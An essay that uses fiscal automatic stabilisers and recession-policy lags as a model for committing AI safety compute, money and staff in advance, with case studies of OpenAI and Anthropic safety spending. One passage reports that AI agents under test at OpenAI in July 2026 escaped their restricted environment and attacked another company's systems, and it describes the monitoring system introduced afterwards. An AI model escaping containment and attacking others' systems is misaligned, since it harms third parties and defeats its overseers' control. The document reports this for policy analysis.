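# Automatic or case-by-case: fiscal stabilisers as a model for committing AI safety spending in advance

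## Two ways to release money, and what AI safety spending consists of

Fiscal policy is a government's use of taxes and spending to influence the economy. In a recession, when output falls and people lose work, governments usually collect less tax and spend more, which supports household incomes and the demand for goods. Part of that change comes from discretionary fiscal policy, which consists of tax cuts or spending that need a new government decision each time. The rest comes from automatic stabilisers, which are taxes and benefits already in law. Without a new decision, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise when the economy weakens, and the reverse happens when it strengthens.

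Companies and governments that pay for AI safety work face a similar choice. They can decide on extra money, computing power and staff each time a more capable system appears or something goes wrong, or they can commit in advance to release set amounts when measured capability rises. Such a commitment would be modelled on fiscal policy, so this section explains the fiscal terms first.

### One household in a recession

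In an invented example with round figures, a worker earns $4,000 a month, pays $800 of it in income tax and takes home $3,200. When the employer closes, the wage and the tax stop, and unemployment benefit of $1,600 a month begins. The household has lost $4,000 of monthly earnings, but the money it can spend has fallen by only $1,600. The public budget absorbs the other $2,400 through $800 in lost tax and $1,600 in benefit payments. If 100,000 workers lose similar jobs, $240 million a month shifts from the government to households without a vote. When the workers find new jobs, the benefit stops and they pay income tax again.

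The tax side also helps people who keep their jobs but work shorter hours. Sheiner and Ng explain in *How Stabilizing Has Fiscal Policy Been?* that tax falls with income both because it is a share of income and because a progressive system charges a lower rate on lower incomes. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first $2,000 a month and 30% above that. The worker on $4,000 pays $200 plus $600, or $800. If their hours are halved, they earn $2,000 and pay $200, so their earnings fall by half and their tax by three quarters.

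Discretionary policy could help the same household, but the legislature would first have to notice the recession, debate it, and vote. It might send every family $1,000 or lengthen unemployment benefit, which in the United States normally lasts 26 weeks. Basic benefits there are automatic, but Sheiner and Ng note that most of the extensions in recent years required legislation, so a worker still unemployed in week 27 usually depended on a vote in Congress.

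A semi-automatic stabiliser falls between the two. Legislators pass it in advance, and it takes effect when a published indicator crosses a set value. For example, a law might extend unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 39 when the national unemployment rate rises above 6%, and return them to 26 once the rate drops below 5.5%. Legislators vote once, perhaps years before the recession, and after that the length of benefits depends on the monthly statistics. Ordinary unemployment benefit needs no such trigger, because each claim follows from one person's loss of a job and total spending grows with the number of claims. The semi-automatic version depends on a single national indicator, so its designers have to choose that indicator well.

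A semi-automatic measure also needs a rule for when it ends. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, in *Automatic Stabilisers and Discretionary Fiscal Policy* (2012), argued that governments may be very keen to cut taxes and raise spending in a downturn but much less keen to do the opposite in a boom, which biases them towards deficits. Automatic stabilisers are roughly symmetrical, but the symmetry of a semi-automatic measure depends on its stopping condition.

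### Inside and outside lags

Economists divide the delay in fiscal policy into two parts. The inside lag is the time from a change in conditions to a decision to act, including the time people take to notice the change. The outside lag is the time from the decision to its effect.

In a 2002 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, part of the US central bank, Carl Walsh listed the steps that make up the inside lag in the United States. Policymakers have to recognise that growth has slowed, propose a package, debate it, pass it and send it to the president to sign. Signs of the slowdown he was describing appeared in late 2000. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee started cutting rates in January 2001, after a quick telephone meeting. Congress passed its stimulus law in March 2002, some fifteen months after the first signs. It had also cut taxes in 2001, but President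 Bush had put that cut on his agenda before there was any sign of a slowdown.

Wren-Lewis distinguishes political delay, the time politicians take to pass a bill, from institutional delay, the time officials take to find projects to spend the money on. Political delay is part of making the decision, while finding projects mostly comes afterwards and so belongs to the outside lag.

An automatic stabiliser has almost no inside lag, because the decision was made before the recession began. It still has an outside lag, because households may save part of a tax cut or adjust their spending slowly. To allow for this when they measure the effect of fiscal policy on output, Sheiner and Ng count a government purchase immediately and in full, but count only part of a change in taxes or benefits, spread over several quarters. Deciding in advance does not shorten the outside lag. For AI safety, the equivalent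 lag is the time it takes to hire researchers, install chips and build tests, and a budget released on time can sit unspent for months if nobody has prepared for it.

### What AI safety resources are, and who holds them

Safety resources are the money, computing power, staff and outside access used to study, test, monitor or oversee AI systems. Outside access means that people who do not work for the developer can examine a model, ideally before its release. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, controls all four internally. Computing power is the least familiar and perhaps the hardest for outsiders to see.

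Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every job on their machines, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. The proposal is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, but the categories work equally well for describing what a developer could release. The shares below come from the paper's example of an imaginary company.

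| Use of computing power | What it covers | Share in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for paying and free users | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | The part of that use which the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | Experiments, data work and training that make models more capable | 64% |
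| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% |

Safety compute, the share of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research or monitoring, would be at most 8% at this company, counting the classifiers and all the non-capabilities research. But Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, so some of what a company calls safety research could be included in the 64%.

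Inside a developer, management decides how to divide all this, and it can change its mind quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's risk framework. Anthropic, a rival developer, saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI's pause was discretionary policy because, although a capability threshold played a part, management made the decision after the events.

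The overhead in Constantin's title is a slightly different case. If monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs, a job of 100 machine-hours takes about 120. As long as the company keeps monitoring switched on, spending on it rises and falls with the amount of work, and nobody has to approve each increase. This is close to how income tax behaves. But the spending follows the volume of computing, which is not the same as the capability of the models.

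Governments release money through budgets. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The announcement followed months of concern over security incidents during testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the wider package, which also covered growth and support for domestic AI firms, a few days before the annual Budget on 28 October. A need that emerges in November has to wait for the next Budget unless ministers find money outside the usual round.

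A testing institute or regulator can move staff and money between projects within the budget government gives it, but it cannot enlarge that budget. It also cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Foundations, the remaining source, generally release money through grants, which their staff or board approves after a researcher applies or a programme officer finds a candidate. They can act quickly because they don't need a legislature's approval. They can pay for salaries and rented computing power, but they have no authority over what happens inside a developer.

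All of these holders can decide case by case, and each has its own inside lag. A release rule would replace some of those decisions with a commitment that states in advance the indicator, the trigger value, the amount released and the condition for stopping. In fiscal terms the rule would be semi-automatic, because growth in AI abilities doesn't release money directly, the way a change in payrolls directly changes tax receipts. Somebody has to publish a value for the indicator first.

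### A number for AI capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is probably the published measure most similar in form to an unemployment rate. It is based on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart, and a harder test has to replace it. Epoch AI describes the ECI as 41 distinct benchmarks combined into one scale, so that models from 2023 and 2026 can have comparable scores even if they have taken few of the same tests.

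The stitching works much as it would with school examinations. If some pupils sit both an easy paper and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second paper is, and an examiner can then place pupils who sat only one of them. Epoch AI does this statistically, with an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each benchmark. In outline, a model has a capability C, a benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

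1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 88%, and one 30 points above it nearly 100%, at which point the benchmark can barely measure further improvement. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the results it has, and scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results for it.

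Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a score of 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" calculated by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

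The highest ECI score on record is 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set on its release on 9 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The publications listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* by 3 December include no higher score. They do include a test on tasks from Epoch's own work, in which none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A high ECI score is evidence of broad ability on benchmarks, but it does not show that a model can do a job to an employer's standard.

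Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for the earlier kind of model at 6 points a year. If the relation with METR's time horizon still held, a 14-point rise would correspond to nearly three doublings of the time horizon in a year. Extrapolating the trend, which Epoch fitted to data from before September 2026, gives a top score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. On the trend line alone, the record would have reached 174 in about April 2027.

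Suppose a developer had promised at the start of 2026 to raise its safety compute from 8% to 12% of the total as soon as the record passed 170, and to keep it there until its newest model had passed a stated set of safety tests. Claude Fable 5.2 would have triggered the increase. Its score was public within two days of its release, twelve days after a British Budget, when the next Budget was most of a year away. The index is an imperfect trigger, since developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and Epoch sometimes revises old scores, but it would have been fast.

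Developers and governments could release safety resources by a rule tied to a measure of this sort, or continue to decide each time. The better choice depends in large part on whether slow decisions are what holds safety work back, and on how well one score can indicate how much safety work a new model needs.

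## What recessions show about delay and automatic response

Since the 1940s, economists have argued over whether governments should fight recessions with discretionary policy or rely on automatic stabilisers. Much of the argument concerns timing. Extra spending helps while people are out of work, but the same money may do harm if it arrives a year later, when firms are hiring again and prices are rising. The evidence from past recessions is more mixed than advocates of automatic stabilisers usually suggest, which matters for any rule for releasing AI safety funds that is modelled on fiscal policy.

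### How late is too late

Milton Friedman wrote about the delays in government action in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) and expressed the problem mathematically in a 1953 essay. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) reduces his argument to two conditions, that a policy has to act at the right time and that it has to be the right size. Friedman was thinking mainly of monetary policy, but the algebra holds for anything that adds to or subtracts from income.

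Let Y be the gap between national income and its normal level if the government did nothing, and let P be the amount that policy adds to income at the same moment. The public experiences Y + P. The standard deviation σ measures how much each of these swings about, and its square is the variance. The variance of the sum is

σY² + σP² + 2rσYσP,

where r is the correlation between Y and P. It runs from −1, when policy always pushes against the cycle in exact proportion, to +1, when it always pushes the same way. Policy makes income steadier only if the total is less than σY², the variance without it. Subtracting σY² and dividing by σP leaves σP + 2rσY < 0, or

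r < −σP / (2σY).

With σY = 2 and σP = 1, policy reduces the variance only if the correlation r is below −0.25. At r = −0.5 the variance falls from 4 to 3. At r = −0.1 it rises to 4.6, even though policy still acts in the right direction on average.

Even a well-timed policy can fail to reduce the variance if it is too large. For any negative r, the best value of σP is −r × σY, and a policy of that size removes a share r² of the variance. A government that knows its timing is poor should therefore do less. With σY = 2 and r = −0.5, the best σP is 1, which reduces the variance from 4 to 3. Doubling the policy to σP = 2 brings the variance back to 4, the same as with no policy.

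An artificial case shows how delay affects r. If the economy moves in a perfectly regular four-year wave, and policy mirrors it exactly but d months late, the correlation is −cos(2πd/48). With the same σY and σP as before, the results are:

| Delay | Correlation r | Variance of income (4 without policy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | −0.71 | 2.2 |
| 9 months | −0.38 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 0.00 | 5.0 |
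| 18 months | +0.71 | 7.8 |

The policy stops helping once the delay reaches just over ten months. That delay includes both the inside and outside lags, because P is the effect on income, not the date of the law. Real recessions are less regular and often short. The average American recession since the Second World War lasted just under 11 months, according to Walsh's San Francisco Fed article.

Friedman thought that lags in practice were variable as well as long, which makes it hard for a government to compensate by acting early. In a 1961 passage reprinted by the American Institute for Economic Research, he also argued that discretionary mistakes last longer because inertia and politics make a wrong policy difficult to reverse, so one bad period tends to follow another.

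Both fixed rules and case-by-case decisions can pass or fail the test set by Friedman's inequality. Friedman's own remedy was a law requiring the central bank to increase the money supply at a steady rate. Bordo and Schwartz favour such a law, but the simulations they review give mixed results. Friedman found that a steady rule would have done better than the central bank's decisions between the wars. For the postwar years up to the mid-1960s, most studies found that discretion did better than a rule of 3% or 4% annual money growth. A later study of nine industrial countries, covering the late 1960s to the late 1970s, found that the rule would have done better.

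### Three American recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, sets the official dates of American recessions, usually long after those dates have passed. The table counts from the month the NBER gives as the start of each recession.

| Law | Recession | Signed | Months from start to signature | First money to households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 tax cut | March–November 2001 | 7 June 2001 | 3 | Rebate cheques, from July 2001 |
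| Job Creation and Worker Assistance Act | The same | 9 March 2002 | 12 | Longer unemployment benefit, from March 2002 |
| Economic Stimulus Act | December 2007–June 2009 | 13 February 2008 | 2 | Payments, from late April 2008 |
| American Recovery and Reinvestment Act | The same | 17 February 2009 | 14 | Lower tax deductions from pay, by April 2009 |
| CARES Act | February–April 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 1 | Payments, from mid-April 2020 |

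The 2001 rebates arrived at about the right time. Auerbach (2002), in *Is There a Role for Discretionary Fiscal Policy?*, attributed this to coincidence at least as much as design, since the tax cut was proposed before the slowdown began. The law of March 2002 was a deliberate response to the recession, but it came four months after the recession had ended. Nobody knew the recession was over when President Bush signed the law. The official estimate of annualised growth in the last quarter of 2001 was 0.2% at the end of January, 1.4% at the end of February and 1.7% at the end of March. The first estimate for the following quarter was 5.8%. The NBER did not announce the end of the recession until July 2003.

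Congress acted quickly at first in 2008, approving payments of up to $600 per adult two months into the recession, long before the NBER confirmed that there was one. But the whole package came to about $150 billion, and the worst of the crisis followed the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers that September. The Recovery Act, of about $800 billion, passed only after a new president and a new Congress took office. Other governments were slow too. Andrle, Barrett and colleagues (2020) note in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* that governments took several months even to announce discretionary responses to the crisis.

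Case-by-case stimulus was fast in 2020. The US Senate passed the CARES Act 96–0 on 25 March, the president signed it two days later, and the first payments of $1,200 per adult reached bank accounts about three weeks after the vote. Stimulus tied to the monthly unemployment rate would probably have started later. The March rate, published on 3 April, was only 4.4%, because the survey was done before most businesses closed. The April rate, published on 8 May, was 14.7%.

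The circumstances were unusual because governments had ordered many of the closures themselves, so politicians did not have to infer the shock from revised statistics. Andrle and colleagues, writing during those weeks, observed that the political will to act formed quickly but that the speed and size of the shock made it harder to deliver support on time. Delivery also depended on what each agency could already do. The federal tax authority had sent similar payments in 2008, but many state unemployment offices had such old computer systems that Congress chose a flat supplement of $600 a week over one matched to each worker's lost wages.

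Congress has found it harder to stop at the right time. Hall (2023), in *Fifteen Years of Aggressive Discretionary Fiscal Policy*, criticises Congress for continuing to stimulate the economy after output had risen above its sustainable level and inflation had reached its highest rate in more than 40 years. The central bank then had to raise interest rates to undo the excess. After the 2008 crisis, support ended too soon. Sheiner and Ng find that fiscal policy held back growth more in 2011–14 than at any time in the previous 30 years, although unemployment was still well above normal. If policy had responded to unemployment as it did between 1980 and 2010, it would have been close to neutral in 2011–14.

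### Why legislators wait

Poor statistics explain only part of the inside lag. Legislators often agree that something has to be done and still take months or years to do it. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) attributes the delay to a dispute over who pays. "Stabilisation" here means closing a large budget deficit, which is nearly the opposite of stimulus, but the paper argues that the same reasoning applies to any policy change with strong distributional effects.

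Their model is a war of attrition, an idea from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. Two groups know how much more tax has to be raised each year. Whichever group concedes first pays more than half of it, and the other pays the rest. Until one concedes, the government covers part of the deficit by damaging means such as inflation and borrows the remainder. Each group knows how much this hurts it, but can only guess how much it hurts the other.

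A group gives up when the cost of holding out a little longer equals the expected gain. If h is the chance per year that the other side concedes and i is the interest rate, that happens when

h × (2α − 1) / i = γ × (θ + ½ − α).

The left side is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, which is the present value of the difference between the loser's and the winner's tax bills in all future years. The right side is the annual cost of waiting, where γ is the part of the deficit that the government covers by damaging means and θ is the extra harm those means do to the group. X cancels because both sides are multiples of it.

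With illustrative values of i = 5%, γ = ½ and θ = 1, if the loser pays 60% of the bill, a group should hold out as long as it sees more than an 11% chance per year that its opponent will concede. If the loser pays 90%, the threshold falls to 2%. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other can bear more than it had hoped, until one of them gives up. There would be no delay if the split were equal, because neither group would have a reason to wait, or if everyone knew which group was suffering more, because that group would concede at once.

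Alesina and Drazen support the model with historical examples. The French prime minister Raymond Poincaré ended his country's crisis in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled one he had tried in 1924. Israel's successful plan of July 1985 included many measures that the government had previously rejected. In Britain after the First World War, the Conservatives were strong enough to impose a settlement, and did so quickly. The model also implies that protecting people from the harm of delay prolongs the delay. For example, people can tolerate inflation for longer where wages and savings rise automatically with prices. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) later tested the model on data from many countries and found that governments were more likely to act in a crisis and soon after taking office.

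The model may help explain why Congress acted so quickly in 2020. Congress borrowed the money, so no group had to accept higher taxes that spring, and waiting would have hurt almost everyone. The model also suggests an advantage in deciding early, when people don't yet know who will need the money. But legislators still have to agree once to adopt an automatic measure, and a war of attrition can delay that agreement too. Andrle and colleagues recommend automatic measures but warn that these need political agreement and may take time to adopt.

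### How much automatic stabilisers absorb

Legislators wrote most tax and benefit rules to raise revenue or protect people from hardship, and steadying the economy was rarely the main aim. Estimates of how well the rules steady it vary widely, partly because economists measure different things.

Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl's *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis: US vs. Europe* (2012) estimates how much of a fall in earnings reaches household budgets, by applying each country's tax and benefit rules to survey data on its households. In a simulation that cut everyone's income by the same percentage, taxes and benefits absorbed 32% of the loss in the United States and 38% in the European Union. When the simulated loss came from a rise in unemployment instead, they absorbed 34% and 47%, since European benefits are more generous. The cushioning effect on spending was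 smaller, at up to 20% in the United States and 30% in the European Union, because some households would have used savings or borrowing to keep up their spending anyway.

Alan Auerbach and Daniel Feenberg instead estimated how much of a shock to national output the American tax system offsets. Their estimate, which Walsh cites, was about 8%. It leaves out benefits, but most of the difference from the 32% arises because it measures the effect on output rather than on household income, and households do not spend all of the income that stabilisers preserve.

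Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis were even more sceptical in *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle* (2016). They modelled an economy in which households save against bad times and the central bank reacts to events. In the model, the existing American stabilisers did little to reduce swings in output, although they steadied consumption. Programmes that insured people against losing their jobs or supported the poor could do more than cushioning incomes generally, and stabilisers mattered more when the central bank could not cut interest rates further. Even where the programmes did little for output, they made people better off by insuring them.

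The size of government seems to be the main influence on how strong a country's automatic stabilisers are. *Fiscal Policy as a Stabilization Tool* (Fatás and Mihov, 2012) studied 23 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. In most of them, automatic changes in the budget did more to stabilise output than discretionary ones. Size matters because tax revenue is roughly proportional to national income, while public spending stays fairly steady. A $100 billion fall in income cuts tax bills by about $45 billion if taxes take 45% of income, but by only about $25 billion if they take 25%. Countries with weaker stabilisers, including the United States, tend to use discretion more aggressively.

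Automatic responses can also make a recession worse. Most American states and cities have to balance their budgets under rules that lawmakers adopted in advance, so when tax revenue falls, they cut spending or raise taxes with hardly any inside lag. Sheiner and Ng estimate that state and local spending cuts offset about a quarter of federal stimulus in a recession, and that the cuts continue for almost five years, whereas federal stimulus peaks after about two.

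### The dispute over discretion

In 2000 the economist John Taylor argued that if the central bank can keep output close to its potential, the government does not need discretionary fiscal policy, though automatic stabilisers could continue in the background. This view was close to a consensus at the time, because the central bank could act faster than the government, within weeks, and was less exposed to politics.

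Alan Blinder replied in *The Case Against the Case Against Discretionary Fiscal Policy* (2004). He agreed that monetary policy was the better tool in ordinary times, but thought it might require fiscal support in very long or deep recessions, or when interest rates were near zero. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to near zero in 2008 and kept it there until 2015.

Auerbach tested how Congress adjusted the federal budget when output fell below the economy's capacity. To exclude automatic changes, he used estimates of what the budget would have been at full capacity. From 1993, Congress responded strongly. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment led it to loosen the budget by about 0.72% of national income in the next quarter, or $75 billion a year at the time. Yet Auerbach found little evidence that discretionary policy had done much to stabilise the economy in recent decades. Economists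 remained very unsure how much Congress's actions changed output.

Sheiner and Ng reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, finding that automatic and discretionary changes each provided about half of the stabilisation between 1980 and 2018. When unemployment rose by one percentage point relative to its natural rate over a year, the two together added 0.6 percentage points to annualised growth. By a common rule of thumb, lowering unemployment by one point takes two points of extra growth, so fiscal policy supplied around 30% of what was needed. This share ranged from 15% to 65% in different periods.

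These figures depend on Sheiner and Ng's weights, which count a dollar of government purchases in full, a dollar of benefits as 90 cents and a dollar of tax cuts as 60 cents. They leave out any reaction by the central bank and count as discretionary everything that is not an automatic stabiliser, including extra tax revenue from a rising stock market. Given those assumptions, they measure how hard fiscal policy pushed against each recession. Auerbach's doubts were about how much that push achieved, so the two results can both be right.

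Hall, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which produces official budget estimates for Congress, gives discretionary policy a larger role and judges it more harshly. He says that before the 2008 crisis it worked against the automatic stabilisers as often as with them. In the 15 years after that, it added almost four times as much stimulus as they did, partly because his period includes the pandemic. Hall calls its timing poor. Its correlation with the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output) was 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the automatic stabilisers over a longer period.

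Discretionary policy looks better under Friedman's inequality. Hall measures the budget balance, which falls when the government stimulates, so his 0.55 corresponds roughly to r = −0.55. A policy with that correlation reduces the variance of income if it is less than about 1.1 times as variable as the economy, and at the best size it removes 30% of the variance. The conversion is rough because the output gap already reflects past policy and the budget moves before incomes do. The 0.98 also somewhat overstates how well timed the automatic stabilisers are, since the Congressional Budget Office calculates their size from the output gap. Still, on Hall's figures, discretionary policy was less well timed than the automatic response but probably better than nothing. His stronger complaint may be about debt, because Congress borrowed heavily in recessions and did not tighten to match in better years.

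### Stimulus released by a rule

A semi-automatic stabiliser could in principle be as large as a discretionary package and almost as prompt as a tax system. Few governments have tried one on a large scale, so the evidence comes mainly from simulations. Andrle and colleagues added a rule loosely based on a proposal by the economist Claudia Sahm to an International Monetary Fund model of a typical advanced economy. Under this rule, the government pays poorer households about 0.7% of national income for each half a percentage point by which unemployment rises above its natural rate, and the payments shrink as unemployment falls.

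They then gave the economy a typical fall in demand under different conditions:

| Conditions | Fall in output after the shock | Chance of a recession in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank free to cut interest rates | About 1.5% | 10% |
| Interest rates at their lower limit, no rule | Almost 5% | 16% |
| Interest rates at their lower limit, with the rule | Close to the first case | 11% |

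The recession odds come from simulating many shocks of the sizes seen in the past. With the rule, the deficit is higher at first, but public debt ends up lower relative to national income because income falls by less. Some of the benefit comes before the government pays out any money, because households and firms that expect help in a downturn have less reason to cut their spending when one begins. A government that decides case by case can't rely on this effect.

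The rule looks better in this comparison than it would in practice. The modelled economy without the rule has ordinary automatic stabilisers but apparently no new stimulus law, whereas Congress passed at least one in each of the three recessions above. A fairer test would compare the rule with a discretionary package that arrives late, or with one that arrives as fast as in 2020. The model also assumes that the government can borrow without alarming lenders, and its shocks resemble past falls in demand, not a pandemic.

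The trigger would also be harder to apply in practice than in the simulation, because its baseline, the natural rate of unemployment, is an estimate that economists often revise. Andrle and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is difficult to measure in real time, and they point to Sahm's use of a moving average of the published unemployment rate as an alternative.

Public investment steadied output somewhat better than payments to households, but only on the assumption that projects were ready to start and that officials would run them efficiently. Andrle and colleagues suggest that governments draw up a priority list of projects before a downturn, so that work can begin as soon as the money is available.

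## Measuring how late AI safety spending arrives

Economists can calculate how late a stimulus law was because a committee dates each recession and Congress dates each law. Nobody keeps a similar record for AI safety. A developer can announce a safety budget without saying when the work will start, and the capability that makes the work necessary may exist inside the company for months before outsiders learn of it. Still, enough dates are public to build a rough table of delays.

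### Four dates for each case

Each case needs four dates: when a capability or warning appeared, when somebody able to act recognised it, when they decided to commit resources, and when the resources were in use. The inside lag is the time from the first date to the third. The outside lag begins at the third date and usually continues past the fourth, because researchers who have new chips may need another year to find anything useful. The table ends at the fourth date because the effect of research is much harder to date.

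The first date is the hardest to set. A fair table measures delay from when the holder of the resources could first have known about the advance. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its managers could have begun planning seven months before a government minister could.

An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data may still be unable to publish the evidence for when a change began. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October 2026, and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic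 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public learned METR's conclusion on 5 November but cannot check when the acceleration began.

The date of use is easiest to establish for computing power. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). If developers published their use of it every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, outsiders could date a shift towards safety to within a fortnight. For staff, the date of use is the day they start work, which can be months after the job advertisement. For grants, it is the day the money reaches the researcher.

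The table also has to include promises that have not been fully kept. Covering only completed cases would make delays look shorter than they are, because it would leave out money that has not arrived. A promise still unmet after ten months should count as a delay of at least ten months.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Over those four years, OpenAI promised to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

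The words "to date" made the pledge a share of a fixed amount of computing power. In an invented example, a company has secured 300 units, partly through contracts for chips it has yet to receive. A pledge of 20% of that is 60 units, or 15 a year if the company spreads it evenly over four years. The company's supply in those years turns out to be 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. The pledge provides 15% of supply in the first year, less than 2% in the fourth, and 4% over the whole period. A pledge of 20% of all computing power over the four years would have provided 300 units, five times as much.

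OpenAI did not publish the size of the stock or a delivery schedule, so outsiders could not check its progress. The team released its first major paper in December 2023, so it was using at least some resources within five months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The evidence that OpenAI did not deliver the promised share comes from people who had worked at the company or knew the team, and there are no published usage figures to check it against.

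### The pause and the monitoring bill of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and attacked another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents of its own. OpenAI immediately stopped jobs in which frontier models might run code on its research machines, according to *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), a short item from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The worrying test results for Astra followed on 7 August.

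By 18 August OpenAI had announced three measures. According to Constantin, it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced a new monitoring system. During the halt, staff strengthened the research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses.

Some of the training had already restarted when OpenAI made the announcement, according to a longer Yicai report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). If the full two weeks had passed by then, the halt began around 4 August, before the Astra results, and the July incident was probably enough to cause it. Even counting from 1 July, the company took no more than seven weeks to recognise the problem, decide what to do and introduce the new measures.

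It is harder to say how much the pause added to safety resources. Stopping a training run frees chips, but they become safety compute only if they are used for safety work. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how many machine-hours moved to safety without a log of compute use sorted by purpose. 刘 quotes internet users who asked what evidence they would ever see of the security work, and others who suspected the pause was publicity or an excuse for disappointing training runs.

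The amount of computing power needed for the monitoring is clearer. OpenAI estimates that it equals 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies widely between tasks. The system has to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a level OpenAI calls "Sol" use tools. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity.

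The overhead for the whole company therefore depends on how much work the system covers. If monitored inference took up 30 of every 100 machine-hours, the overhead would add 6 machine-hours. OpenAI told customers it would not bill them for this, so it bears the cost itself. Its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, according to investor figures that 刘 cites. Losses of that size give OpenAI a reason to trim the coverage later, and the 20% figure would not change if it did.

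### Anthropic's 6% estimate

Anthropic published its own estimate in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, sets out most of the estimate's limits. The estimate covers only one week. Anthropic left out work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the classifiers that check for misuse, so the figure is probably an underestimate. Safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of the chips could support a larger share of the researchers. Anthropic describes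 the measurements as prototypes, and no outside body has yet verified them.

Press reports also differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research computing power that goes to AI-driven research. A release rule that used either measure would first need a precise definition of it.

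An estimate from a single week cannot show a delay, but it can serve as a baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive promised to redouble the company's efforts on safety and alignment (Amodei, 2026). If Anthropic repeated the estimate each month, outsiders could see when that promise began to increase the computing used for safety. They would need the total amount of research computing as well as the safety share, because if the total doubled and the share stayed at 6%, the computing used for safety would also double.

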